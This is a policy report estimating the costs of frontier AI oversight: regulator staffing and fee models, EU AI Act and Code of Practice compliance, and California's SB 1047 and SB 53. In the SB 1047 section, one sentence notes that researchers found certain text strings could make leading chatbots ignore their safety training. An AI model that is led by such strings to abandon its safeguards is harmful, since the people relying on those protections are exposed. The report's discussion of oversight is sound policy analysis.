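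The European Central Bank supervises about 110 of the euro area's most important banking groups, mostly through teams of its own staff and national officials. It charged banks about €650 million for 2023, nearly all of which these large groups paid, and national authorities charge separately for their own work. Bank supervisors have far more to examine than AI supervisors would. JPMorgan Chase had about a quarter of a million employees in 2012, while a frontier developer has thousands. But bank supervisors can check capital and liquidity against numerical limits, and nobody has worked out an equivalent for loss of control over an AI model.

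The DSA team is the closest match, since it works for the same Commission under the same staff rules and oversees some of the same companies. In 2025 it was responsible for about 25 very large online platforms and search engines, so the promised 200 staff would mean about eight for each. Christoph notes that the team was larger than the AI Office's and could draw on officials with years of experience in competition cases. The DSA team opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers, but fined no one in the first year. The Commission first fined X in December 2025, about two years after opening the case.

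Platforms are easier to supervise than AI developers in one respect, because much of what they do is visible from outside. A researcher can open an account and see whether a platform labels its advertisements or removes illegal posts, but nobody outside a developer can test a model that it has not released. National authorities also share the work of supervising platforms, especially in Ireland, where many of the companies have their European headquarters. An AI regulator would therefore probably need more than eight people per developer, and 15 does not look excessive against any of the three comparisons.

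### Taxes or fees

Taxpayers currently pay for the AI Office, AISI and CAISI. According to the Council of the EU's document, the Commission also wants to fund its new AI supervisors from the Digital Europe Programme, which is part of the EU budget. The AI Act contains no supervisory fee for developers, so the EU would need new legislation to charge one.

The case for fees is that developers create the need for supervision and can afford to pay for it, and that a government that charges them does not have to cut other spending. In the example, each of the seven developers would pay $5.4 million a year. That would be about 1 percent of revenue for a company just at the $500 million threshold in Anthropic's proposal, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

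A fee turns the administrative cost of oversight into a compliance cost for developers, some of which may reach customers through higher prices. The oversight itself costs the same, so an estimate of a law's total cost has to count this money once, either as the regulator's spending or as the developers' fees.

### The Digital Services Act fee

The DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for the Commission's supervision of them. The Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them among the companies, mainly according to how many people in the EU use each service. No company has to pay more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide after-tax profit. The first round raised about €45 million for 2024.

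Meta and TikTok challenged their bills. Meta objected that some companies with many users paid nothing because they had reported a loss, which left others to pay more. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled for both companies on procedural grounds. It held that the Commission should have adopted its method of counting users in separate legislation rather than in its decisions on individual companies. The court annulled the decisions without rejecting the idea of a fee, and kept their effects in place for up to a year so the Commission could correct the procedure.

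The cap would cause more trouble for AI. A company needs a profit of about $10.8 billion before 0.05 percent of it reaches $5.4 million. Some AI developers have lost money for years while growing quickly, and under the DSA formula they would pay nothing, however much of the regulator's time they took up. Google, which makes large profits from advertising, would pay in full. A fee based on revenue or training spending would avoid this, though developers would then have reasons to dispute how the regulator measured it.

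### Full cost recovery

A 2019 law, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover approximately its whole budget, apart from certain excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. A reactor's operator pays a yearly fee of about $5 million, plus a little over $300 for each hour NRC staff spend on its inspections and applications.

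The hourly charge would suit frontier AI because a developer that released a model every month would pay for 12 times as many reviews as one that released a model every year. The yearly fee could then cover the specialists and lawyers, whom the regulator needs in any case. But a developer might put off asking the regulator for advice if it had to pay by the hour.

Recovering a regulator's full costs from the companies it regulates becomes harder when some of them leave the industry. The number of American reactors fell from 104 in 2012 to the low nineties a decade later. The NRC could not shrink at the same rate, so operators worried they would have to cover the closed plants' share. Congress responded by capping the yearly fee for operating reactors in the 2019 law. In the staffing example, if seven developers became three, the regulator's costs would fall by about a quarter, but each remaining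 developer's bill would rise from $5.4 million to about $9.3 million.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, creates an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for the cost of regulating them. The amended act appears to require large frontier developers to share the new office's costs in the same way. California's legislators had also considered charging developers fees earlier, while drafting SB 1047.

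### Stable funding and dependence on the firms

Fees protect a regulator from yearly budget fights only if it can spend the money without yearly approval. Congress still sets the NRC's budget each year, and the fees repay the Treasury afterwards. A CAISI funded in the same way would have been just as exposed to the stopgap law and the delays in Congress. The OCC can spend what it collects from banks without a yearly vote, and Congress has also let it set salaries outside the normal civil service scale. The freedom to set salaries may matter more for an AI regulator, because fee income would do little to help the AI Office hire engineers if the Commission's pay scales still applied to them.

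A regulator can come to depend on the companies that pay it. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised American savings banks until 2011, was funded by their fees, and one of them, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15 percent of its revenue. A Senate investigation found that the office's examiners identified serious problems with the bank's lending year after year, but the office did little to make the bank fix them. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008. The fees gave the office a reason to keep its largest payer content, though they may not have caused its leniency, since other regulators also missed or tolerated risky lending in those years.

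If seven developers paid equal shares, each would provide about 14 percent of an AI regulator's budget. Even so, a developer would have less leverage than Washington Mutual did. American banks could change regulators by changing their type of licence, as Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, did when it moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. A developer that sells in the EU has no other regulator to move to, and could avoid the AI Office's fee only by leaving that market.

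A legislature can weaken the remaining leverage by writing the fee formula into law, so that officials never negotiate fees with a company they are investigating. It can also let the regulator keep a reserve. In the example, $5.4 million would replace any one developer's fee for a year, which is enough time to recalculate what the others owe.

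## What do the EU rules for general-purpose AI cost a developer?

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI probably add between €4 million and €14 million a year to what a large frontier developer would spend anyway. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of developing a leading model. A small developer just above the systemic-risk threshold would pay less in total, but perhaps 4 or 5 percent of what its model cost. These estimates are rough because the only detailed public estimate seems to date from 2023, before the EU had settled the rules. The often-quoted figures of 17 percent and €400,000 come from a study of a different part of the law.

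### The duties in the AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk, so Article 53 covers many companies that are nowhere near the frontier. Each of them must:

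- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a detailed summary of the content it used for training.

A company that releases its model under a free and open-source licence can skip the technical documentation and the information for other companies, unless the model has systemic risk.

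Article 55 adds the more expensive duties, which apply only to models with systemic risk. The duties are evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, corrective measures and security. The security duty covers both the model and the physical equipment it runs on.

Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide for companies, calls these duties burdensome. It argues that companies must keep monitoring their training compute, because they have only two weeks to notify the Commission once a model qualifies as a systemic risk. Counting compute should cost a frontier developer very little, but legal advice may cost more. Quinn Emanuel expects disputes over which models are general-purpose and who is responsible for a model that several companies worked on. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but it still has to meet the duties while the Commission decides.

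These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than any plausible estimate of the cost of complying.

### What the Code of Practice adds

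The Act does not specify how a developer should evaluate a model or how much testing is enough. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supplied much of that detail in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code has 12 commitments: one on transparency, one on copyright, and ten on safety and security that apply only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

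The transparency chapter mostly creates paperwork. Developers fill in a standard form about each model and keep it for ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the copyright chapter, developers' programs that gather text from the web must follow website owners' standard instructions about what they may take, and developers need safeguards to stop the model from reproducing protected works word for word.

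The safety chapter requires more. A developer must first write a framework that explains how it will find, measure and limit systemic risks. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests frontier models, has published a free template for one. The template covers risk tiers, how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, when it expects its models to reach higher tiers, who is qualified to run evaluations, and how it will monitor a model after release. The company's own specialists still have to work out what to write in each section.

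The developer then evaluates each model and sends the AI Office a report on the risks and protections before release. BCLP, another law firm, notes that the developer should also make clear who is responsible for overseeing systemic risk, including at senior level where appropriate. The Code accepts many kinds of evaluation, which take very different amounts of work. Running a model on a set of written questions may take an engineer an afternoon. A human uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task, requires recruiting and supervising participants, sometimes for weeks.

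Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A developer can skip this testing if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

After releasing a model, the developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure caused by the model, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days to report a death caused by the model. Meeting the two-day deadline requires people who are available all year, however rarely incidents occur.

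The Code gives no estimate of what all this costs. It states only that assessing and reducing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### Who signed, and why Meta refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. A company that signs doesn't have to devise its own way of showing that it complies with the Act, and the Commission may take the company's commitments into account when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, and Quinn Emanuel expects the Commission to examine them more closely.

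Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports. He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond what the Act requires. The same month, the chief executives of 44 large European companies asked the Commission to postpone the rules for general-purpose models by two years.

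Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Google signed the whole Code but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe, in particular by departing from existing copyright law, delaying approvals or exposing trade secrets.

Meta and xAI objected most to legal risk and copyright, and Google also worried about secrecy and delay. None of these objections was mainly about the cost of writing documents or running tests. Companies have reasons to exaggerate how much a rule will hurt them, so they would probably have complained more about the paperwork if it were a large burden. The one chapter that xAI accepted, on safety, is the one that requires the most staff. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published their own safety frameworks before the Code existed, so they had already done some of the work it requires.

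### The Future Society's estimate

The most detailed estimate of these costs is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, a memo that The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, published in December 2023 as negotiators prepared for their final round of talks on the Act. The memo estimates the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, because this was the strictest version of the rules under discussion. It counts only the costs that the law would add to what developers already did.

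The memo starts with a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and assumes that the developer needs five more people for three months to evaluate it. Three are lawyers or operations staff on €200,000 a year. Two are researchers on €424,906, which was the highest salary that The Future Society found in Anthropic's job advertisements for this kind of work:

((3 × €200,000) + (2 × €424,906)) ÷ 4 ≈ €362,500

An outside evaluation comes next and costs about €92,000. Experts work for ten days at $3,000 a day (about €27,600 in total), and their organisation charges €30,000 for support. The developer also assigns one and a half of its own staff to help them for a month, which costs about €34,400. The memo assumes that one model in ten fails and needs a second evaluation, which raises the average to €101,162.

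Finally, the developer spends €30,000 on technical documentation and €330,000 on a quality management system, a set of written procedures a company uses to check its own work. The three items total €823,662.

The Future Society compares the compliance cost with the developer's investment in the model. It estimates that a model of this size requires €60.7 million, made up of €13.5 million for AI chips, €5.8 million for other hardware, €41.4 million for staff and a small amount for electricity. The compliance cost is therefore equal to 1.36 percent of the investment. The memo gives 1.34 percent, apparently because it adds the compliance cost to the investment before dividing.

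| Training compute | Extra evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality system | Total | Investment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | €508,000 | €161,000 | €360,000 | €1.03 million | €457 million | 0.22% |
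| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

The share falls because investment grows much faster than the cost of compliance. Between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, training compute increases a hundredfold and the developer has to buy about a hundred times as many chips, so its investment rises 33-fold, while the cost of compliance rises only 1.7-fold. The memo assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes the extra evaluation take a third longer, and that larger models fail their outside evaluations more often. The cost of documents and procedures does not change.

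### How well the estimate holds up

The negotiators did not adopt Article 28b. Under the final Act, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is general-purpose but below the threshold for systemic risk, so its developer normally has no Article 55 duties, including the evaluations that make up more than half of the 1.34 percent. The Act also does not require makers of general-purpose models to have a quality management system, which accounts for most of the rest. Of the costs in the memo, only the €30,000 for documentation clearly remains, which is 0.05 percent of the investment. The developer would also have to pay for a copyright policy and a training-data summary, but even ten times the documentation cost would be only 0.5 percent of the investment.

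The memo includes no costs for reporting incidents, monitoring models after release or improving security, though developers of frontier models must now do all three. It also assumes that developers would reduce most risks without a law, since they already trained their models to avoid harmful speech. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but it may not hold for a company under pressure from a rival.

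The quality management figure is also weak because it comes from a 2021 study of much smaller AI products. That study valued staff time at €32 an hour, while the rest of the memo uses San Francisco salaries. The study's €330,000 appears to include up to €30,000 for documentation, which the memo then counts again. The memo may also overstate the cost by including the full price of a quality management system for each model, since a company can use one system for many models.

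The memo doesn't explain its assumption that a developer would need five extra people, but the number makes little difference for a 10^26 FLOP model. Fifty people would raise the total from €1.4 million to €7.2 million, which is still less than 0.4 percent of the investment.

The investment figures matter more, because The Future Society counts the full price of the chips, even though a developer can reuse them for its next model or rent them instead. Chips rarely reach their rated speed during training. If A100s average 40 percent of it, a developer would need about 2,500 of them instead of a thousand to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year. Renting them for a total of 22 million chip-hours, at an assumed $2 an hour, would cost about €40 million, compared with €192 million for the hardware in the memo. With the same staff costs, the model would cost about €80 million instead of €234 million, and compliance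 would rise from 0.42 to 1.2 percent of the total.

The Future Society also wanted a particular result. It used the estimate to recommend stricter rules than those being negotiated, arguing that they would not hinder innovation. But it published its assumptions, so anyone can change them, and several raise the estimated cost of compliance. Its conclusion about the largest models does not depend on any single assumption.

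### A new calculation for 2026

The example below uses the memo's method, but with the duties in the final Act and the Code, and with higher salaries. It assumes €900,000 a year for each technical specialist, in line with the $1 million salaries at top AI companies, and €350,000 for lawyers, policy staff and others. Both figures are roughly double the memo's or a little less. The example also doubles the daily rate for outside experts.

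The first developer invests €1.99 billion in a 10^26 FLOP model, as in the memo. The second uses rented chips and spends €80 million on a model just over the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk.

| Task | Assumption | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra evaluation | Two technical and three other staff, for just over five months (large) or four months (small) | €1.27 million | €0.95 million |
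| Outside evaluation | The memo's working days, support charge and repeat rates | €0.75 million | €0.23 million |
| Model documents, copyright policy, data summary, safety framework and report | One technical and four other staff for six months | €1.15 million | €1.15 million |
| Monitoring and incident reports | One technical and one other member of staff all year | €1.25 million | €1.25 million |
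| Total | | €4.42 million | €3.58 million |
| Share of investment | | 0.22% | 4.5% |

For the large developer, the total is three times the memo's estimate but still a tiny part of the investment. If the developer releases four versions of the model in a year and repeats everything except the monitoring each time, it spends €13.9 million, or 0.7 percent of the investment. It would probably spend less, because it could reuse much of its framework and many of its tests.

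These are incremental costs, so they exclude work the developer would do without the law. Suppose the large developer already has 30 technical specialists evaluating its models, at a cost of €27 million a year, and the law now requires their work. Counting their cost raises the compliance cost for one release to €31.4 million, or 1.6 percent of the investment. The choice of figure can make the rules look expensive or cheap, but the 0.22 percent holds only if the developer would have kept all 30 specialists without the law.

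The argument that compliance is cheap is weaker for the small developer. Two-thirds of its compliance costs are for documents, monitoring and incident reports, which cost a small company as much as a large one. Assuming San Francisco salaries exaggerates the burden on a European company. At half these salaries, compliance would cost about €1.9 million, though the company's other staff would also cost less and its total investment would be smaller. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways, which should also reduce their costs.

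The burden on companies near the threshold is also likely to grow. 10^25 FLOP gets cheaper each year as chips improve, while model evaluators' salaries have been rising. If the same model cost €40 million instead of €80 million, the small developer's €3.58 million would be 9 percent of its investment. Quinn Emanuel similarly argues that higher compliance costs make developers less competitive when their models cross the threshold but are much smaller than the best-known ones.

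Neither total includes the cost of better security or of releasing a model late, both of which could be much larger than the salaries in the table.

### Where 17 percent and €400,000 come from

Both figures come from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The Commission asked for the study while preparing its first proposal for the AI Act. That proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so the study estimated the cost of the planned rules for high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses, such as software that decides which students a school admits.

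One estimate is based on a hypothetical average AI product that cost €170,000 to develop. Its maker would need to do work on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. These tasks would take 343 hours, which would cost €10,977 at €32 an hour. Extra data and security testing would add €5,500, and a fifth of one employee's time would add €12,800. The total would be €29,277 a year, or 17.2 percent of the development cost.

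The 17 percent figure is high because the product is small. For a €1.99 billion model, the same €29,277 would be 0.0015 percent of the cost. Testing a frontier model would take more than 343 hours, but the study gives no evidence that the cost would rise in proportion to the price of the chips. If it did, 17 percent of €1.99 billion would be about €339 million a year, enough to employ about 375 technical specialists at €900,000 each.

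Even for small products, the 17 percent figure applies only to a company that was not already doing any of the required work. Renda and colleagues estimated that by 2025 companies would do about 36 percent of that work in their normal business, which reduced the cost to €18,629, or 11 percent.

The €400,000 figure comes from another part of the study, on the cost of certifying a product. The researchers interviewed Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips, about a company with 100 employees that wanted to sell one medical device. If the company had no quality management system, it would spend between €193,000 and €330,050 to set one up and get the product approved, and another €71,400 a year to maintain the system, for a first-year maximum of €401,450. Six of the 11 experts who gave written feedback at a workshop thought Cobbaert's figures were the most realistic. The Future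 Society used the same €330,000, so more than 40 percent of its estimate for a 10^24 FLOP model ultimately comes from Cobbaert's experience with medical devices.

The Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank that opposed the proposal, made both figures famous. Its press release by Mueller, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, warned that a small or medium-sized company using a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000. The €31 billion matches 17.2 percent of €182 billion, the total AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025 under the study's higher forecast.

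That calculation treats every AI product as high-risk. CEPS, the research institute that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that only about 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk and that companies already did part of the required work. With both corrections, the study's projections for the same five years total €1.0 billion to €2.4 billion. Certification would raise the upper figure to about €4.4 billion, a seventh of the amount in the press release.

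In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller defended his estimate by saying it took quality management systems into account. Commission staff replied that including their cost would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system. But the €31 billion follows from the 17 percent alone, which does not cover that cost. Mueller was more convincing when he argued that the real dispute was over how many AI systems would count as high-risk, since nobody could know that number in 2021.

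An EU official told Tech Monitor that the €400,000 figure was the most a company could pay, and that it was for a firm of 100 people, not the small business of up to 50 in the think tank's report. For a company with 50 employees and no existing system, Renda and colleagues estimated between €216,000 and €319,000.

These figures are still cited. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) write that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost, and cite €400,000 as the upper estimate for some types of system. They do not limit the 17 percent to high-risk products. A newer estimate could be misapplied in the same way, because it too is for a high-risk system. In 2024 Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that compliance for such a system would cost roughly $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year after that.

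A frontier developer could face costs like these if it sold a high-risk product, such as a recruitment tool built on its latest model. These costs would be in addition to what it spends complying with the rules for the model itself.

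## What would SB 1047 have cost, and what do the later state laws cost?

SB 1047 would probably have cost a frontier developer about $6 million a year, or less than 1 percent of a $1 billion training run. This is a rough estimate based on assumed staff numbers, because the best-known industry study of the bill did not estimate compliance costs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out SB 1047's most expensive duties and probably cost less than half as much. Complying with several state laws adds little cost as long as the states accept the same documents, but it would add far more if each state required its own tests or audits.

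### What SB 1047 required

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning those above its thresholds for compute and cost. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol that described how it would test for critical harms and was specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer would also have had to protect the model against sophisticated hackers and be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled.

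The developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm before releasing it or using it for anything except training and testing. It had to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release or use the model.

From 2026, SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. It would also have required a senior executive to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and the company to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Employees would have had an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on the company's response.

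SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a penalty if a violation caused death, injury or damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum would have been 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of compute, those maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million, in addition to any damages.

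Some of SB 1047's cost would have fallen on operators of large computing clusters, which would have had to check the identity of any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model and be able to cut off that customer's access.

### How the bill changed during 2024

FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation, lists 12 texts of SB 1047 from between February and September 2024. An estimate of the bill's cost therefore depends on which text it refers to, and people kept raising many objections after the provisions they objected to were gone.

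The March version of SB 1047 was the hardest to comply with. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer would have had to decide before training a model whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, with a margin for safety. If it could not, it would have had to put safeguards in place before training. The March version also covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model likely to perform about as well on common tests, with no minimum cost. Developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach a given level of performance, so this definition could eventually have covered quite small companies.

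By June the bill had a second condition, that the training compute must cost more than $100 million. The California Legislature's draft of 3 July kept that condition and still required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. It also required executives to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

In August legislators replaced the requirement of reasonable assurance with a duty to take reasonable care, a more familiar standard in American law. They also removed the criminal penalties for perjury and the Frontier Model Division, a planned state regulator.

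| | February to March | July | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Above 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of compute | Same as July |
| Fine-tuned versions of covered models | No separate threshold | Above 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Above 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million |
| Main standard | Rule out hazardous capabilities or add safeguards | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
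| New state regulator | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division, under a new board | A board, but no division |
| Fees for developers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside audit | As appropriate | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 |

Most of these changes made compliance cheaper, but the audit became more expensive because it would have started two years earlier. Removing the division would have spared developers its fees. *SB 1047*, as introduced in February, let the division charge developers, and a June draft required it to raise enough to cover its reasonable costs. Under the final text, taxpayers would have paid for any state supervision.

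### What the state expected to spend

Gillmore (2024) reported in *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats up AI Debate* that staff of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee estimated SB 1047 would cost the state up to $10 million a year. The cost could have been higher if the state needed more supervisors or the law led to many court cases. The $10 million figure equals CAISI's whole federal budget for 2026.

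Gillmore's article appeared on 15 August, the day the committee passed the bill. The July draft was still the latest published text, so the $10 million probably includes the Frontier Model Division. The final bill should have cost less, but not $10 million less, because the attorney general would have received the compliance statements and incident reports in the division's place. The state's Government Operations Agency would also have had to update the compute thresholds every year and write rules for auditors.

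### The study that predicted companies would leave

The best-known estimate from SB 1047's opponents is Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, a six-page slide presentation dated 12 August 2024. It concludes that the bill would cause "substantial portions" of California's AI industries to close or leave the state.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of business groups against the bill, promoted the study in a CalChamber Alert article titled *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*. Neither the study nor the article says who paid for the study.

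Encina Advisors listed what California's AI industry was worth in 2023 and argued that the state might lose some of it. AI start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area, for example, had received $27.4 billion of investment, or 52.6 percent of the world total. Encina described the potential loss as difficult to quantify and did not estimate how many companies would leave. It also did not calculate what a developer would spend on a protocol, a test or an audit.

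The study's employment figures are for research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, a much broader industry than frontier AI. The 3,496 workplaces counted include many laboratories with no connection to large AI models, and their 111,259 employees paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax. California would lose about $19 million a year if 1 percent of them left and $930 million if half left, but the study gives no reason to prefer either figure.

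It also describes a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as a 32 percent increase, when it is 132 percent, and the Chamber repeated the mistake.

The prediction depends on legal uncertainty rather than the cost of paperwork. Researchers had shown that certain strings of text could make several leading chatbots ignore their safety training, so Encina Advisors doubted that any developer could promise that its model posed no unreasonable risk. That criticism was fair for the July draft but weaker a week later, when the standard became reasonable care, because a company can show that it took reasonable care even if someone still misuses its model.

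Other critics worried about the bill's effect on models that anyone can download and modify. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that its penalties and restrictions would harm open-source development across the United States. A developer cannot control what others do with their copies of a model, yet the bill would have required it to take reasonable care over many modified copies too. The cost of that duty is hard to calculate and could be much larger than the cost of compliance staff.

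Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, pointed out that it applied to companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters. A developer that moved to Texas would still have had to comply or stop offering its models to Californians. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco since SB 53 took effect, but that law requires too little of developers to test the study's prediction.

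### Did the $100 million threshold keep the burden small?

The bill's supporters replied that start-ups had nothing to fear. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the requirements as "not onerous". They applied only to models with more than $100 million of training compute, and regulators could not lower that amount without a new law. The assessments were similar to what the large developers already claimed to be doing. In June 2024 the staff knew of no existing model that would be covered.

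The July draft counted only the cost of computing power, at average cloud prices, towards the $100 million, which excluded researchers' salaries and the purchase of data. Encina Advisors, quoting the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, still objected that nobody could tell whether such expenses counted. Their argument about fine-tuning (training an existing model further) was better, because at that point a company that fine-tuned a covered model with enough compute became responsible for it, however little the compute cost.

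Few start-ups could have afforded that much compute in 2024. With the A100 chips and prices from the EU example, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $130 million. But newer chips are cheaper to use and prices keep falling, so the $10 million minimum that legislators added in August would have protected more companies each year.

Supporters were right that the $100 million threshold has the same advantage. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP would cost about $440 million on those A100s. As that price falls, a limit based only on FLOP, like the EU's, covers smaller and smaller companies. A dollar limit prevents this, especially if it rises with inflation, as SB 1047's would have.

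### A rough estimate for one developer

The example below uses roughly the same salaries as the EU example, $1 million a year for technical specialists and $400,000 for other staff. It counts only incremental costs. The staffing and the $1 million audit fee are assumptions.

| Task | Assumption | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol or framework, with public reports | One technical and four other staff for six months | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
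| Extra tests before release | Two technical and three other staff for six months | $1.6 million | None set by law |
| Shutdown capability | Two technical staff for three months | $0.5 million | Not required |
| Outside audit | Auditor's fee | $1.0 million | Not required |
| Incident reports, compliance statements and whistleblower channel | One technical and one other member of staff all year | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
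| Total | | $5.8 million | $2.7 million |

SB 1047 would have added 0.6 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, or 1.7 percent if every figure in the table were three times as high. For a company just above the threshold, $5.8 million would have been nearly 6 percent of the $100 million it spends on compute, but a smaller share of its total spending, which includes salaries and data.

A large developer that already had a safety framework and a testing team might have spent less than $5.8 million. The table leaves out delays, legal liability and protection against sophisticated hackers, any of which could cost more than everything in it.

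### Anthropic's letter and the governor's veto

Anthropic would have had to comply with SB 1047, so its opinion is some evidence of how heavy the burden would have been. In July 2024 it asked legislators for several changes, including removing the Frontier Model Division, and they made some of them. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was substantially improved and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", although the company was not certain of this.

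Amodei argued in his letter that the required protocols resembled policies that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted, which suggests that the bill would have added little to those three companies' costs. Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive, since compliance would have cost more for rivals that lacked such policies. OpenAI opposed the bill and warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

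When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected to regulating models by their size and did not argue that developers could not afford to comply. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) quotes his complaint that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether it was used in a risky setting. He added that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

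Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to the argument that regulating a handful of developers is cheap. If some companies below the threshold build dangerous models, the law costs little partly because it doesn't cover them. Newsom may also have worried about driving the industry away, since his veto message mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Encina Advisors had used the same count, from a list in *Forbes*.

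### What SB 53 dropped

Wiener introduced a narrower bill in 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly's vote, calls the bill "extremely light-touch". Most duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. Developers with less revenue only have to publish a shorter report on each new model.

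A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report on the risks it assessed. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life.

SB 53 does not require the shutdown capability or pre-release assessment that SB 1047 would have required, and it does not forbid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer can choose its own tests, but it is then legally required to do what it promises in its framework. This may tempt some developers to avoid promising expensive tests.

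The July 2025 draft of SB 53 still would have required a yearly audit from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. A separate proposal that year, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), would have set up a state enrolment system for AI auditors. Legislators also cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million in the July draft to $1 million per violation in the final law.

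Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, still opposed the bill, arguing that it required an impractical amount of planning for speculative dangers and would burden start-ups in particular. In its letter, it also criticized a threshold of $100 million in compute costs, which the September text no longer used. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to write the framework.

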